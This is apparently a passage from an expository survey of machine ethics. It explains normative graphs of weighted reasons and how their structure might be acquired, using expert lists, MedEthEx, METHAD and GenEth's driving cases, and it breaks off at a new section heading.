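# Acquiring the structure of a normative graph: machine-ethics proposals for deciding which considerations are relevant

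## What a normative graph is and what its structure contains

A normative graph is a formal representation of a moral decision. It contains the options open to an agent, the reasons for and against each option, and the further facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel those reasons. Each reason and each further fact has a number for how much it matters, and a computer can use these numbers to work out which options are permissible. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) introduced the graph under this name as a way of giving moral information to machines. The paper shows how to estimate the numbers once somebody has drawn the rest of the graph, but leaves open who should draw it and how. Other researchers have proposed methods that could be used for this, from lists written by experts to questions put to language models, though most of them were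 designing for other systems.

### Three approaches to machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics try to design artificial agents that can act in ethically acceptable ways. Such an agent needs moral information in a form it can use, and its designers need a way to get that information. Since a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, researchers have classified approaches to this problem as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid.

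Designers who work top-down write the moral information themselves, in a symbolic language such as logic. Anyone can then trace a decision back to the rules behind it, but the designers have to anticipate all the ways circumstances might matter. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) notes that developers often have to write the norms by hand. Finding the facts that suspend a norm or bring it back into force can be even harder.

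Bottom-up designers train a system instead. Delphi, a neural network trained on a large collection of moral judgements in ordinary language, handles new situations impressively well. Other systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe a recent trend towards this method, which has sidelined moral philosophy in the field. They object that such an agent can offer no real justification for a decision beyond the uninformative one that it maximised the reward. Its designers also cannot easily tell what it has learned.

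Hybrid approaches try to keep the legible symbols while also learning from data. Normative graphs are a hybrid approach that uses symbols for the structure and machine learning for the weights. Somebody still has to anticipate how circumstances matter, but now encodes this in the structure of a graph instead of a set of rules.

### Weighing reasons

The graph formalises a picture of morality that many philosophers share, which Alcaraz and colleagues call the weighing-reasons model. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an option but doesn't settle the matter by itself. Suppose you are on your way to a dinner you promised to have with a friend, and you pass a drowning child. The child's danger is a reason to stop, and the promise is a reason to walk on. You must save the child because the child's danger is the weightier reason. The promise still counts, however, and Knoks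 and Slavkovik point out that it helps explain why you feel you owe your friend an apology.

Every reason has a polarity (for or against) and a weight. The usual image is a pair of scales, with reasons for an action in one pan and reasons against it in the other. The action is required if the reasons for it are heavier, forbidden if the reasons against it are heavier, and optional if the two sides balance.

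Most facts about a situation are irrelevant to the decision and are never weighed. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone is deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. It is relevant that people are dying for want of a doctor, but not that the doctors are on average 179 cm tall. Any sensible account of the decision has to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and the weighing-reasons model does not specify how. This is much of the model's appeal, because it means that rival moral theories can all use it. An act utilitarian counts only the consequences of actions as reasons, while a follower of W. D. Ross admits seven different kinds of reasons, including promises. In the model, they disagree mainly about which facts are reasons. *The Weight of Reasons* (Tucker 2025), the fullest philosophical treatment of the scales metaphor, compares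 an account of weighing to an equation whose variables nobody has filled in. A designer who adopts the model therefore has a way to represent moral information but still has to supply that information.

Some facts are not reasons themselves but affect how much a reason weighs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, someone's need for help is a reason to help them. That reason is weightier if you are the only person around, and less weighty if they brought the trouble on themselves. Both facts are modifiers. The first is an amplifier, which makes a reason weightier, and the second is an attenuator, which makes it less weighty. An undercutter reduces a reason's weight to zero, as coercion arguably does when a promise is made at gunpoint. "Consideration" is the general term for reasons, modifiers and undercutters.

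Philosophers dispute how much a reason can change from one context to the next. Alcaraz and colleagues take a moderate position. They hold that every reason has a default weight that is the same everywhere, but its final weight in a particular case may differ because of a modifier or undercutter present in that case. Tucker, who holds a similar view, compares default weight to mass, which stays constant while an object's weight depends on whether it is in your living room or in outer space. On this view, if context changes the weight of a promise, anyone drawing the graph has to identify the fact responsible and include it, which can be demanding.

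### The formal definition

Formally, a reason is a list of four items, $(p, c, w, r^+)$ or $(p, c, w, r^-)$, where $p$ is the fact, $c$ is the option it bears on, and $w$ is its default weight, a non-negative number. The last item gives the reason's polarity (for or against). Modifiers and undercutters have the same form, except that $c$ is another consideration and the last item marks an amplifier, an attenuator or an undercutter. Because $c$ can be any consideration, a modifier may act on another modifier, and chains of modifiers can be any length.

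A normative graph is a pair $(O, \Delta)$. $O$ is a finite set of mutually exclusive options that together cover everything the agent can do. $\Delta$ is a set of considerations, each of which bears on an option in $O$ or on another consideration in $\Delta$. Alcaraz and colleagues consider only finite graphs without cycles, so that no fact can indirectly modify itself. This restriction also makes it possible to calculate the final weights, starting from the considerations that nothing else affects, whose final weights equal their default weights, and working back towards the options.

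For the final weight $f(\delta)$ of a consideration $\delta$, the simplest of their rules is additive:

$$f(\delta) = u(\delta)\cdot\max\Big(0,\; w(\delta) + \sum_{a \in A^+(\delta)} f(a) - \sum_{a \in A^-(\delta)} f(a)\Big)$$

$A^+(\delta)$ and $A^-(\delta)$ are the amplifiers and attenuators of $\delta$. The factor $u(\delta)$ is 0 if $\delta$ has an undercutter whose own final weight is above zero, and 1 otherwise. The final weight of $\delta$ is therefore its default weight plus the weights of its amplifiers minus the weights of its attenuators, with a minimum of zero. An undercutter with any positive final weight, however small, reduces the result to zero.

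Each option $o$ then gets a balance, the final weights of the reasons for it minus those of the reasons against it:

$$M_o = \sum_{\delta \in R_o^+} f(\delta) - \sum_{\delta \in R_o^-} f(\delta)$$

The options with the highest balance are permissible, and all others are forbidden. If only one option has the highest balance, it is required. This differs slightly from the image of the two pans, because an option can have more for it than against it and still be forbidden if another option has a higher balance.

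*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) had already proposed adding up reasons on a graph. It proposed summing the strengths of the reasons that support each option, as the most intuitive way to combine them.

### The cake example

Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Yesterday your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Now you are on a video call with her, with the cake in front of you, and your niece sits beside you, looking hungry. Either of you would enjoy the cake. Your niece stole a toy from another child earlier today, and it would be unfair to reward that with cake, but she sincerely regrets the theft. Your mother sees the look on your niece's face and releases you from your promise. Your only options are to eat the cake or give it to your niece.

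The scene contains seven considerations. The default weights are stipulations, and the final weights follow from the additive rule.

| Fact | Type | Bears on | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | reason for | eating | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | reason for | eating | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | reason for | giving | 3 | 3 |
| Your niece would enjoy it | reason for | giving | 2 | 2 |
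| Your niece stole a toy | reason against | giving | 3 | 1 |
| She regrets the theft | attenuator | the theft | 2 | 2 |
| Your mother released you | undercutter | the promise | 3 | 3 |

The release cancels the promise, which leaves only your own enjoyment in favour of eating, so eating scores 2. The regret reduces the theft's weight from 3 to 1. Giving therefore scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and you are required to give your niece the cake. Alcaraz and colleagues also define three other rules for final weights, which multiply and divide where the additive rule adds and subtracts. The choice of rule makes no difference in this example, because all four reduce the theft's weight to 1.

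Now suppose that whoever drew the graph had overlooked something.

| Considerations in the graph | Giving | Eating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 2 | giving is required |
| Without the regret | 2 | 2 | both are permissible |
| Without the release | 4 | 4 | both are permissible |
| Without either | 2 | 4 | eating is required |

The default weights are the same in every row. When the regret and the release are both missing, the verdict is reversed even though every remaining number is correct, so checking those numbers would not reveal the mistake. Leaving out a single reason can also reverse the verdict. Without the hunger, giving falls to 1 and eating wins with 2. The regret and the release are easier to overlook than the hunger, because neither bears directly on who should have the cake.

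### Ties, and a rival account of weighing

The two ties in the table also show a weakness in the rule for permissibility. Under that rule, an agent has a free choice only when two balances are exactly equal, so the slightest change to one side removes the choice. Real permissions are less easily lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bystander who could save a child from a burning building but would be severely burned. Intuitively, the bystander may stay outside. If the child is holding a small dog, there is a little more reason to go in, yet the bystander may still stay outside. If the two options had been tied, the dog would have made the rescue compulsory. Exact ties will also be rare where weights can take any decimal value, so a machine that follows the rule will nearly always find only one permissible action.

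Tucker answers the problem by giving each reason two weights. Its justifying weight is how good it is at making an option permissible, and its requiring weight is how good it is at making a permissible option required. For example, the pleasure of eating out can justify spending money that would have fed five hungry children, but it would not require you to eat out even if the money could have fed only one. An option is permissible when, compared with each alternative in turn, the justifying weight behind it at least equals the requiring weight behind the alternative. Streit's thesis *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (2024), which also builds a machine-ethics framework on weighted reasons, uses the same distinction to resolve paradoxes about acts that go beyond duty.

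Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, turned Tucker's theory into a formal system and tried it on an invented custody dispute. The child has a closer bond with the father, which gives his side a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3. The mother lives in a better school district, which gives her side weights of 6 and 2. Custody for either parent is permissible if the justifying weight on that parent's side is at least as great as the requiring weight on the other side. The father's 7 exceeds the mother's 2, and her 6 exceeds his 3, so the judge may choose either parent even though their weights are not tied. In this system, a fact is a reason for one option compared with one particular alternative, so each fact needs new weights for each comparison. When a parent asks for shared custody as well, the two entries that described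 the case become six. Acquiring such a structure would therefore take more information than Alcaraz and colleagues ask for.

### Four things to find out

Even the simpler graph requires four kinds of information besides the weights. An acquisition method has to supply the options and the considerations. It has to classify each consideration as a reason, an amplifier, an attenuator or an undercutter, and give each reason its polarity. It also has to specify what each consideration bears on. A method may do well at one of these tasks and contribute nothing to another, and the cake example shows how each can go wrong separately.

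The scene rules out cutting the cake in half only by stipulation, and in an ordinary kitchen that would be the obvious option. An option missing from $O$ gets no verdict, and the arithmetic doesn't show that it is missing, because there is always a best option among those listed.

Mistakes about type can be just as serious. Someone who thought the niece's regret was a performance to get the cake might enter it as an amplifier of the theft. The theft would then weigh 5, giving would score 0, and eating would be required. A wrong polarity does similar harm. If the niece's enjoyment is entered as a reason against giving, the score for giving again drops to 0. Polarity does leave some room for choice, however. Tucker argues that when only two options compete, a reason against one is a reason for the other. Entering the theft as a reason for eating, rather than against giving, would change both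 scores by the same amount and leave the verdict unchanged. With three options, the two entries are no longer equivalent, because a reason for eating also favors eating over the third option.

Finally, a consideration can be present and correctly typed but attached to the wrong thing. If the regret weakened the promise instead of the theft, it would have no effect, because the release has already cancelled the promise. The theft would keep its full weight of 3 and the options would tie at 2, which is the wrong verdict even though the graph contains every relevant fact.

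### One graph for a domain, a smaller one for each case

Alcaraz and colleagues plan to draw one large graph for a whole domain, meaning a limited range of decisions that a machine might face, so that nobody has to draw a new graph for every decision. They treat each case as a subgraph, the part of the domain graph whose facts hold in that case. If your mother had not released you, the right subgraph would lack the release. If your niece had stolen nothing, it would lack both the theft and the regret, because the regret would have nothing to attenuate. They mention the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, as another possible domain.

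A domain graph represents cases compactly. If all of its $n$ considerations are reasons, it covers $2^n$ possible cases. Modifiers and undercutters lower the number because they cannot appear without their targets, and a graph consisting of one long chain covers only $n + 1$. The cake graph has seven considerations and covers 72 cases.

But the division creates a second task, because someone or something must then recognise which of the domain graph's considerations are present in each new case. In the cake example, the correct subgraph for a case in which your mother never released you is identical to the faulty one drawn by someone who failed to notice that she did. The graph alone doesn't show whether a consideration was left out because it was absent from the case or because nobody noticed it.

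Alcaraz's thesis makes a closely similar division in an algorithm that explains the decisions of opaque systems. A "universal graph" relates everything that might influence a decision, and a "contextual graph" keeps only the nodes that match the facts of the situation. Producing the contextual graph is mechanical because the facts are values of fixed attributes, such as size or speed, and the program deletes the nodes that do not match. Moral considerations seldom take that form. Judgement is needed even to establish whether a child's regret is sincere, or whether a remark on a video call releases someone from a promise.

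Alcaraz and colleagues assume that the structure of the domain graph is known, and that there is a set of training cases in which somebody has already identified the relevant considerations and the permissible options. Their own contribution is a genetic algorithm that searches for default weights to fit the verdicts in those cases. They say that they have no original proposals for obtaining the structure or the cases, and that they could adopt well-known ones from the machine-ethics literature. The closest system they find there is GenEth, whose makers ask experts which features of a domain are ethically relevant. The only source they name for their own graphs is also domain experts, such as professional ethicists, who could describe the normative structure of cases in some well-understood area. They are optimistic about this approach but had not tried it. All the graphs in their experiments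 were random, and they left the quality and consistency of experts' graphs for later work.

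## Lists of considerations written in advance by experts

The most direct way to obtain the structure of a normative graph is to ask experts to write it down. They can usually draw on existing work, since moral philosophers have argued over lists of duties for about a century and many professions have codes of conduct. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes work that draws on the laws of war, the Rules of the Air and the British Highway Code.

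People can also inspect a written list. A doctor who disagrees with an entry can say so and the designers can change it, which is much harder with a neural network like Delphi. A machine that advises on one kind of medical decision needs only the considerations that matter for that decision. It doesn't need a universal list, which particularists, who doubt that there are general moral principles, would expect to fail.

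### Two ready-made lists

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives Ross's seven duties as fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends), gratitude (returning favours), justice (treating people as they deserve), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement. Ross allowed that the list could change. He offered no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties beyond consulting intuition.

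In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published a shorter list for medicine in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Three of their four principles (beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) are also on Ross's list, and the fourth is respect for the patient's autonomy. Clinicians can use the principles without first deciding whether utilitarians or Kantians are right. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares the list with one rival, the ADC model, which sorts moral considerations by agent, deed and consequence.

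In the cake example, a list like Ross's supplies only part of the graph. Your promise falls under fidelity, your niece's hunger under beneficence and the stolen toy under justice. But none of the seven duties covers your mother's release or your niece's regret, because Ross listed kinds of reasons and neither of these is a reason for or against an option. Someone who relied on his list alone could easily leave out the modifier and the undercutter, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

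The duties are also abstract. A reason in a normative graph is a particular fact, but a duty such as justice doesn't specify which facts fall under it. Designers who start from a list of duties therefore have to write a second, more concrete list.

### MedEthEx

Anderson and colleagues began with a program called Jeremy, which considers only pleasure and displeasure. The user estimates how much of each an action would bring to each person and how likely it is. The program multiplies each amount by its likelihood and adds the results. Anderson and colleagues moved on from Jeremy because most ethicists reject the theory behind it, which could permit killing one person to save five.

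Another of their early programs, W.D., implemented Ross's duties. According to Zhong and colleagues, MedEthEx replaced those duties with the principles of biomedical ethics. MedEthEx advises only on whether a health worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues used three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles and left out justice. They chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do.

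An expert scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again may prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may bring no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. These give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them.

| Patient's refusal | Harm prevented by trying again | Benefit of trying again | Fully autonomous? | Verdict |
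|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | severe | large | yes | accept |
| Drug to ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | none | some | no | accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | some | some | no | try again |
| Simple surgery for a facial growth, apparently out of depression | none | large | no | try again |

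For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores −2 on non-maleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, so the differences are −4, −4 and +3. A technique called inductive logic programming then searches for rules that fit all four cases and exclude the same cases with the options swapped. Let $n$, $b$ and $a$ be one option's lead over the other on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. According to the rules the program found, that option is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

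- $a \geq 3$
- $n \geq -1$, $b \geq -3$ and $a \geq -1$
- $n \geq 1$ and $a \geq -2$
- $b \geq 3$ and $a \geq -2$

The worker should challenge a refusal only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and trying again would prevent some harm or bring a large benefit.

These rules cover all 18 cases, which is less remarkable given that the antibiotic case alone settles the nine involving a fully autonomous refusal. A refusal that prevails when the patient's life is at stake also prevails when less is at stake. Anderson and colleagues also take the result to support Ross's view that harm matters more than lost benefit. But the four training verdicts fit equally well with a rule that treats the two alike. That rule assigns one point for some harm or some benefit and two for severe harm or a large benefit, and a less than autonomous refusal is challenged whenever the total is at least two.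 The two rules disagree only when trying again would prevent some harm and bring no benefit. MedEthEx gives the answer Anderson and colleagues wanted in that case, but only because its search favours rules that mention few duties.

People had chosen the two options, the three duties and the scales, and the machine learned only how the duties trade off. The program treats any two patients with the same three pairs of scores as the same case. If ethicists reached opposite verdicts on those patients, no rule about these duties could fit both verdicts, and somebody would have to add a duty. The Andersons later built a system, GenEth, around such contradictions.

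Anderson and colleagues used logical rules because they thought fixed weights could not capture how duties relate, and their own cases show that they were right. Suppose the program gave the duties weights $N$, $B$ and $A$, multiplied the differences by these weights, and added the results. The antibiotic case would require $3A > 4N + 4B$. The chemotherapy case would require $2N + 2B > 2A$, and therefore $4N + 4B > 4A$. Together these give $3A > 4A$, which is possible only if $A$ is negative, meaning that respect for autonomy counts against an option.

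A normative graph can still reproduce the verdicts if it treats "the decision is fully autonomous" as a strong amplifier of the reason to accept the refusal. Anderson and colleagues had in effect found a modifier, but they recorded it as the difference between +1 and +2 on the autonomy scale.

To address the problem of abstraction, they planned a branching series of questions for each duty, based on what ethicists know about the dilemma, that leads the user to a score. They also specified that for a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation and be free of both outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. This is workable for one dilemma, but it requires experts to write far more than the names of three duties.

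### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents the Medical Ethics Advisor, METHAD, a program designed to handle many dilemmas, including abortion, consent by minors, futile treatment and the withdrawal of treatment. In every case, it assesses whether a proposed treatment should go ahead.

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by weighted links. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is capable of making decisions. Others stand for principles, such as autonomy. Through a positive link, an increase in one node raises another, and through a negative link it lowers it. At each step, every node $i$ takes a new value

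$$A_i(t+1) = S\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,A_j(t)\Big)$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the link from node $j$ and $S$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the value between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. It then reads its advice from an output node, where 0 means strong opposition to the treatment and 1 means strong support.

METHAD's map has only 21 nodes and 54 links, so a person can read it. Medical ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which to connect. A genetic algorithm, the kind of method Alcaraz and colleagues use, then found the links' weights and signs (positive or negative). The ethicists could check afterwards whether the signs made sense.

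The experts spent much of their effort turning principles into facts that a user could enter. They represented beneficence by the expected gain in life expectancy and quality of life, and the chance of achieving it. For autonomy, the user enters how capable the patient is of deciding, whether the patient is of age, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. In a normative graph, most of these would be modifiers. Being of age, for example, affects how much the patient's wishes count but is not itself a reason for or against an operation. A fuzzy map has only one type of link, so the experts did not have to distinguish modifiers from reasons.

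Meier and colleagues left out the principle of justice because they found no agreement on what a fair distribution of medical resources is. Health systems also differ widely in practice. Some aim for the greatest total benefit and others for equal access or freedom of choice, and each aim makes different facts relevant. Experts can evidently agree that justice belongs on the list and still disagree about what it requires and which facts bear on it.

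The team trained and tested METHAD on 69 cases from published casebooks. When a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. METHAD's recommendations matched the ethicists' in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. In the test cases, agreement was 92% for patients' refusals of treatment, 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, although there were only three mental health cases. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, calls the overall figure good for a pilot but much too low for clinical use.

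Early in training, METHAD made errors in the situation at the centre of MedEthEx, where a fully competent patient refuses a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. Its support for treating the patient anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Meier attributes this to too few such refusals in the training data, and the team reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy was decisive. The form of the map may also have contributed. A competent refusal seems to cancel the case for treatment, as an undercutter would, but a link in a fuzzy map can only raise or lower a value. Training on extra cases can make that effect very strong, but if an expert could draw an undercutter, a single one would be enough.

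The most familiar objection to expert lists is that designers cannot foresee every circumstance that will matter. Meier and colleagues accept that their twenty inputs may be too few. They warn that if users could not report that a treatment would lower the patient's quality of life, METHAD would learn to recommend any treatment that extended life enough, even if the patient spent the extra year in excruciating pain. Training would also attribute the missing fact's effects to the other inputs, which would distort their weights. *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, which presents a newer advisory system, criticizes METHAD for already missing concrete details of cases and the perspectives of patients and families.

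The usual reply is that a list can change. Meier and colleagues can add nodes and links to their map, and they intend a human to supervise its use. Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis*, finds that maps drawn once by experts are often too rigid, while maps updated from data alone can stop making clinical sense, so he builds expert corrections into the learning. His method is for diagnosis, but it would carry over to ethics. However, it works only if somebody notices that a consideration is missing, and a low score is weak evidence of that. METHAD's score of 75% could be due to missing considerations or to the small number of training cases.

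### Systems written entirely in logic

Some designers specify every consideration themselves instead of having the system learn any. Zhong and colleagues describe how Jean-Gabriel Ganascia formalised Aristotelian ethics, Kantian ethics and Benjamin Constant's theory of principles in a non-monotonic logic, where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In such a logic, lying can be forbidden in general but permitted when it would save someone from a murderer. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a workbench for encoding ethical theories, testing them with automated theorem provers and trying out different logics. One of its case studies is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) extends the approach to balancing values in property disputes over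 wild animals, which also required encoding legal and everyday knowledge. A prover can find a contradiction between rules, but it can't detect that they all omit a morally important fact. Zhong and colleagues note that people still have to encode all the relevant information by hand, and that these systems work best in well-defined environments.

### The objection to intuition

Anderson and colleagues rely on experts' intuitions both to adopt a list of duties and to label the training cases. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think machine ethics should not rely on intuitions. They argue that intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features of a situation, and that it makes little sense to build self-driving cars to avoid human error and then train them on fallible human judgement. Ethicists also disagree, and a machine may have to act before they reach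 agreement.

Their evidence against ethicists was weak at first. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are sound. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make a stronger case, citing several studies in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

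The Andersons reply that long, deep thought about ethics produces expertise. They train their systems only on cases where experts agree. A system that advises people can pass the hard cases to its user, though a self-driving car cannot. The evidence of bias also seems to count more against verdicts on single cases than against a list like Ross's, which philosophers have had decades to criticise. The public might still not accept the list.

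Hooker and Kim also object to treating autonomy as a quantity. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 people by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each person's benefit counts for 1, the violation of her autonomy has to count for −10,001 to rule this out, yet −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. The objection assumes that the system adds up its scores, but MedEthEx does not. Its first rule lets a fully autonomous refusal prevail whatever the other scores are. The objection is stronger against a normative graph, which weighs considerations by adding them, so its designer would need an undercutter to cancel the benefits.

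Hooker and Kim's most telling example concerns the structure of the Andersons' list. A patient declines a pill that would make them slightly more comfortable, and a machine has to decide whether to notify the overseer. The Andersons count notification as a violation of autonomy, so their system stays silent. Hooker and Kim deny that notification violates autonomy. They checked the book the Andersons relied on, by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and found only Buchanan and Brock's opinion, with no justification for it. If Hooker and Kim are right, the Andersons' list contains a reason that does not exist, and it should be deleted whatever its weight.

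Hooker and Kim would derive such judgements from deontology, the tradition that understands ethics in terms of rules and duties. On their account, every action rests on an action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and you violate people's autonomy when you interfere with their action plans. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but that preference is not an action plan, so notifying the overseer does not interfere with any plan. If notification led to a loss of privileges the patient planned to use, it would interfere, unless the patient had given informed consent to that arrangement beforehand. The derivation therefore adds consent, which is missing from the Andersons' scoring and would be an undercutter in a normative graph, and gives an argument for why it matters.

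The method is less helpful in finding the reasons that go into a plan. A plan passes one of Hooker and Kim's tests if you could still achieve your purpose even if everyone with the same reasons acted as you do. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren without an emergency to avoid being late for a meeting with the boss. If the driver's reasons are the meeting and the heavy traffic, the plan passes, because those circumstances are rare and the city would not crack down. If the reason is the importance of being on time, the plan fails. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true to the driver's reasoning, but leave humans to find it.

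## GenEth: new features found through contradictions between cases

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties before they trained it. Two of them, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, later looked for a way for a machine to learn the duties too. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson 2011) proposed that a machine could learn the features of dilemmas through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014) presented a program that conducts such a dialogue.

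GenEth starts with no features. An ethicist describes a type of dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, scores the degree to which each is present in each action, and says which action is better. GenEth then derives a rule that fits all the verdicts so far and can also be applied to new cases.

The Andersons expect more agreement among ethicists about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another, and they think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. Entering a disputed case into GenEth at least shows whether two ethicists named different features, scored the same features differently, or balanced the same scores differently.

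### How GenEth represents a case

GenEth's representation has five parts.

- A feature is a morally relevant property of an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives its degree, which is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent.
- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. An action's score on a duty to maximise is the same as its score on the feature. For a duty to minimise, the sign changes.
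- An action is a list of its scores on all the duties.
- A case is the difference between two such lists. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's gives a positive case, and subtracting the other way round gives a negative case.
- A principle is a rule for when one action is preferable to another.

The principle has the same form as the rules MedEthEx learned. Let $\Delta d_i$ be the lead of action $a_1$ over action $a_2$ on duty $i$. Then $a_1$ is preferable to $a_2$ if

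$$(\Delta d_1 \geq v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \geq v_{n,1}) \;\vee\; \dots \;\vee\; (\Delta d_1 \geq v_{1,m} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \geq v_{n,m})$$

Each bracket is a clause, and each $v$ is the minimum lead required on one duty. A minimum can be negative, which means an action can be somewhat behind on that duty and still meet it. An action only has to meet all the minimums in one clause.

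### Learning from driving cases

The Andersons' main example is a car that must decide whether to take control from a driver who may be speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The example eventually has five features, each with a duty to maximise it. For each duty, the table gives the preferred action's score minus the other action's.

| Case | Preferred action | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy | Keeping to the speed limit | Preventing imminent harm to people |
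|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. The driver starts to brake for a hay bale, with a vehicle too close behind and no way to change lanes | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
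| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Like MedEthEx, GenEth learns its principle by inductive logic programming. It starts with one clause whose minimums are as low as possible, so that it covers every case. It then raises the minimums until the clause covers no negative case. If that also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause for it and repeats the process.

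For case 1 the ethicist names three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Each action scores from −1 to 1 on each feature, so one action's lead over the other runs from −2 to 2. The starting clause sets the minimum leads at (−2, −2, −2), which covers the positive case (0, 0, 2) but also the negative case (0, 0, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case. At this stage an action is preferable unless it is two points behind on autonomy.

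Case 2 has the same features but contradicts that principle, because taking control is right even though it is two points behind on autonomy. GenEth restarts from the lowest minimums and produces two clauses. An action is preferable if it leads by at least 1 point on staying in lane, or if it is at most 1 point behind on each of staying in lane and autonomy.

In case 3, the ethicist introduces two more features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. GenEth adds both to its list but keeps the same principle, because the second clause already covers the case. Respect for autonomy is enough to explain the verdict, so GenEth does not yet have to take the passenger's emergency into account.

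Case 4 needs no new features but does need wider ranges. The ethicist scores taking control at −1 on preventing a collision and leaving the driver in control at −2. On the old scale both would have scored −1 and the difference would have disappeared. GenEth widens the ranges for collisions and for harm to run from −2 to 2, and now needs three clauses:

- a lead of at least 1 on staying in lane
- a lead of at least 1 on preventing a collision
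- a lead of at least −1 on staying in lane, −1 on autonomy and −3 on preventing harm

The collision clause covers case 4, because taking control scores one point better on collisions. Taking control also scores four points better on preventing harm to the driver, so a clause about harm would have fitted just as well. Harm gets its own clause only in the principle learned from all six cases. Case 6 makes that clause necessary, because the ethicist scored the two actions there as equal on collisions.

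The final principle has five clauses, and it accepts an action that meets any of them. Three clauses require the action to be at least one point ahead of the alternative on a single duty, which is staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing harm. The fourth requires it to be at least one point ahead on the speed limit and at most one point behind on preventing harm. The fifth requires it to be at most one point behind on every duty except preventing a collision, where any score is allowed. The Andersons chose this method partly because it works with few examples and lets anyone trace a clause back to the cases behind it.

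They also call the principle's answers to new cases provisional, with good reason. Suppose one action would spare the car a dent but leave someone badly hurt, so that it scores 1 point better than the alternative on collisions and 4 points worse on harm. The action is preferable under the collision clause, while the alternative is preferable under the harm clause. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that GenEth treats two such actions as equally good, so a system that follows the principle may choose either. Adding another case would correct the mistake, but only if someone thinks of one.

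### When two cases contradict each other

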